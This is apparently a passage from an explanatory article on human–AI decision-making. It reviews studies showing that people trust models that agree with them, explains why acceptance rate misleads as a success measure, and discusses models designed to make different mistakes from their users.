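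All the advice in the experiment was sound, so accepting more of it could not make anyone's answers worse. An exploratory analysis suggests that accepting more of it improved the experts' final answers. If a model makes mistakes, people who have become more receptive to its advice may accept more of its mistakes too.

### Do people trust a model more because it agrees with them?

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) separated agreement from accuracy. They asked 301 crowdworkers to predict whether people at real speed-dating events had wanted to see their dates again. For the first 20 predictions, they chose cases in which most participants in an earlier study had been confident. The majority had been right in 14 of these cases and wrong in the other six.

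The researchers then built three models that each got 14 of the 20 cases right. The table compares the most and least agreeable models with the majority view.

| | High-agreement model | Low-agreement model |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the majority | 20 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Right where the majority is right (14 cases) | 14 | 8 |
| Right where the majority is wrong (6 cases) | 0 | 6 |
| Right overall | 14 | 14 |

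The low-agreement model could have corrected all of the majority's mistakes, while the high-agreement model could have corrected none of them. But participants received no feedback on accuracy, and they thought the high-agreement model was more accurate. In ten more cases, chosen because people found them hard, all three models gave identical predictions. Participants who had seen the high-agreement model were more likely to follow both the correct and the incorrect predictions.

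This gives a disagreement penalty some support, because a model that contradicts people less when they feel sure may have more influence when they are unsure. But the model would gain that influence by agreeing with people, whether or not they are right. Lu and Yin warn that people may rely too much on a model that shares their biases and too little on one that would offset them. If doctors are confident but wrong about potassium, a model that agrees with them will seem more trustworthy, even when it gives bad advice about something else.

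Telling people how accurate a model has been may be a more honest way to gain their trust. In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right either 50% or 80% of the time. After that, reliance depended mainly on the stated accuracy, and earlier agreement with the model no longer had a clear effect. A hospital could show doctors how often its model had been right in cases where doctors disagreed with it. Doctors might be harder to persuade than these participants, who were crowdworkers guessing about strangers' dates and had little professional pride at stake.

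### Why acceptance rate is a poor measure of success

If agreement makes people follow good and bad predictions alike, a rising acceptance rate doesn't show that decisions are improving. Other changes to a system can also make people accept more of both. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) found that giving people information about a model's training data, design or performance made them follow its recommendations more often, whether the recommendations were correct or not. Some followed incorrect recommendations on tasks they would have got right by themselves.

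Suppose a model advises on 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user who is right 70% of the time without help tries three versions of the system.

| Version | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Acceptance rate | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 68% | 80 |
| Advice with a persuasive explanation | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 88% | 76 |
| A model that repeats her own answer | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 100% | 70 |

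The acceptance rate rises at each step while her decisions get worse. A developer who saw only the acceptance rate would choose the last version, even though it is useless.

Researchers often measure either the agreement rate, which is the share of all final answers that match the model's, or the switching rate, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the user adopts the model's answer. If a user agrees with the model from the start in 70 cases out of 100 and switches in 10 of the other 30, her agreement rate is 80% and her switching rate is 33%. The 80% figure makes the model look influential, although it changed only 10 answers. According to *Why not both?* (2023), users' self-confidence can distort analyses based on either measure. Someone who is sure of her answers may seldom switch however good the model is, so a difference between two groups of users may reflect their confidence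 rather than the models they used.

### Models whose mistakes differ from people's

Some researchers think a model should be trained or tuned to be right where its users are wrong, which means contradicting them more often there. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this idea in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, using an online game called Stall Catchers. Volunteers in the game help Alzheimer's research by watching clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether the blood is flowing or has stalled.

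The researchers simulated three AI assistants that were equally accurate overall but made different kinds of mistakes. Volunteers were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones. They benefited from an assistant that missed few stalls but raised more false alarms, because they could tell when a vessel it called stalled was actually flowing.

Suppose one assistant makes 20 mistakes, all false alarms, and another makes 20, all missed stalls. If volunteers notice 90% of false alarms but only 40% of missed stalls, two of the first assistant's mistakes remain and 12 of the second's. Volunteers would override the first assistant 18 times and the second eight times, so a developer who chose the assistant with fewer overrides would pick the one that leaves more mistakes uncorrected.

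The benefit also depended on the user's skill. Novices improved but didn't become as accurate as the AI, while the best volunteers could usually tell when to follow it. Results varied most among people who were about as accurate as the AI, and some of them got worse with its help.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, explain mathematically why it is valuable for a person and a model to make different mistakes. In the simplest case, each makes forecasts with a typical error of 10 points, and the person takes the average. If their errors are unrelated, the typical error of the average is 7.1 points. If the errors have a correlation of −0.5, so that one forecast tends to be too high when the other is too low, it falls to 5. If the correlation is 0.96, it is 9.9, so the model barely helps.

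That calculation assumes she knows the model is as good as she is. Byun and Wilder ask when someone who is unsure of the model's quality can still be certain that using it will improve her forecasts on average. In their basic model she can find a way of combining the two forecasts that guarantees an improvement only if

$$\gamma < \delta \times \frac{\text{variance of her forecasts due to error}}{\text{total variance of her forecasts}}$$

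Here γ measures how strongly her errors and the model's move together in the worst case she considers possible. δ measures how closely the model's forecasts follow the truth, again in the worst case. If her errors and the model's are unrelated or tend to be opposite, γ is zero or negative, so the condition holds for any model she knows is somewhat informative.

If the expert and the model tend to make the same mistakes, the condition gets harder to meet as her forecasts improve. If δ is 0.4 and half the variation in her forecasts is error, γ has to be below 0.2. If only a tenth of the variation is error, γ has to be below 0.04. A skilled expert may therefore get no benefit from a model that shares even a few of her mistakes. Training the model on her corrections would tend to raise γ, because the model would learn her errors along with her knowledge. Penalizing the model for contradicting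 her would also tend to raise γ.

Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation between people's errors and the models' errors was 0.963 for events in ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, and 0.216 for the results of 43 social science experiments. The ForecastBench correlation probably makes people and the models look more alike than they are. Even forecasters who give every event its correct probability have correlated errors, because when an event with a 50% chance happens, everyone who forecast 50% has the same error.

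Asking the model to think differently, such as by arguing against the obvious answer or looking for what people might have missed, helped a little. Only one of 12 combinations of instructions and tasks produced a negative correlation. In that case, on the social science experiments, combining the forecasts reduced the mean squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone. Byun and Wilder conclude that developers will probably have to train models specifically to complement people, but haven't yet trained one. Different mistakes are only useful if the model is also informative, since a model that guesses at random also makes very different mistakes from a doctor's.

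### Asking an expert who will probably disagree

The disagreement can also come from another person. De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski (2022), in *Doubting AI Predictions*, propose a system that finds an expert likely to disagree with the AI about a case and suggests asking her for a second opinion. They describe two ways to find her. One is to train a separate model on each expert's past decisions and choose the expert whose model differs most from the AI. The other is to train a single model on all the experts' decisions and measure each expert's influence on the prediction, as in the study of the child maltreatment hotline. The system then chooses the expert who would push the prediction furthest in the opposite direction.

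De-Arteaga and colleagues tested both methods on 98 colposcopies, magnified images of the cervix. Six doctors had independently judged the quality of each image, and they disagreed on two thirds of them. In those cases, the method based on influence found a doctor who disagreed with the AI 72% of the time, and the method with separate models did so 64% of the time. The influence method needs less data on each doctor. It also spread requests for second opinions more evenly, so no single doctor would have to give most of them.

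The experiment shows that a system can find an expert who disagrees with the AI, but not that hearing from her improves the decision. The researchers leave that question to future studies with people. Because the system selects for disagreement, her objection is also weaker evidence against the AI's answer than a randomly chosen expert's would be. Suppose each of six experts independently disagrees with the AI in 20% of the cases where it is right. At least one of them will then disagree in 74% of those cases (1 − 0.8⁶). The person deciding would therefore need to judge the dissenter's reasons, not just note that she objected. If a developer later trained the next model on these second opinions as if they came from randomly chosen experts, that model would learn to greatly overestimate how often experts disagree with it.
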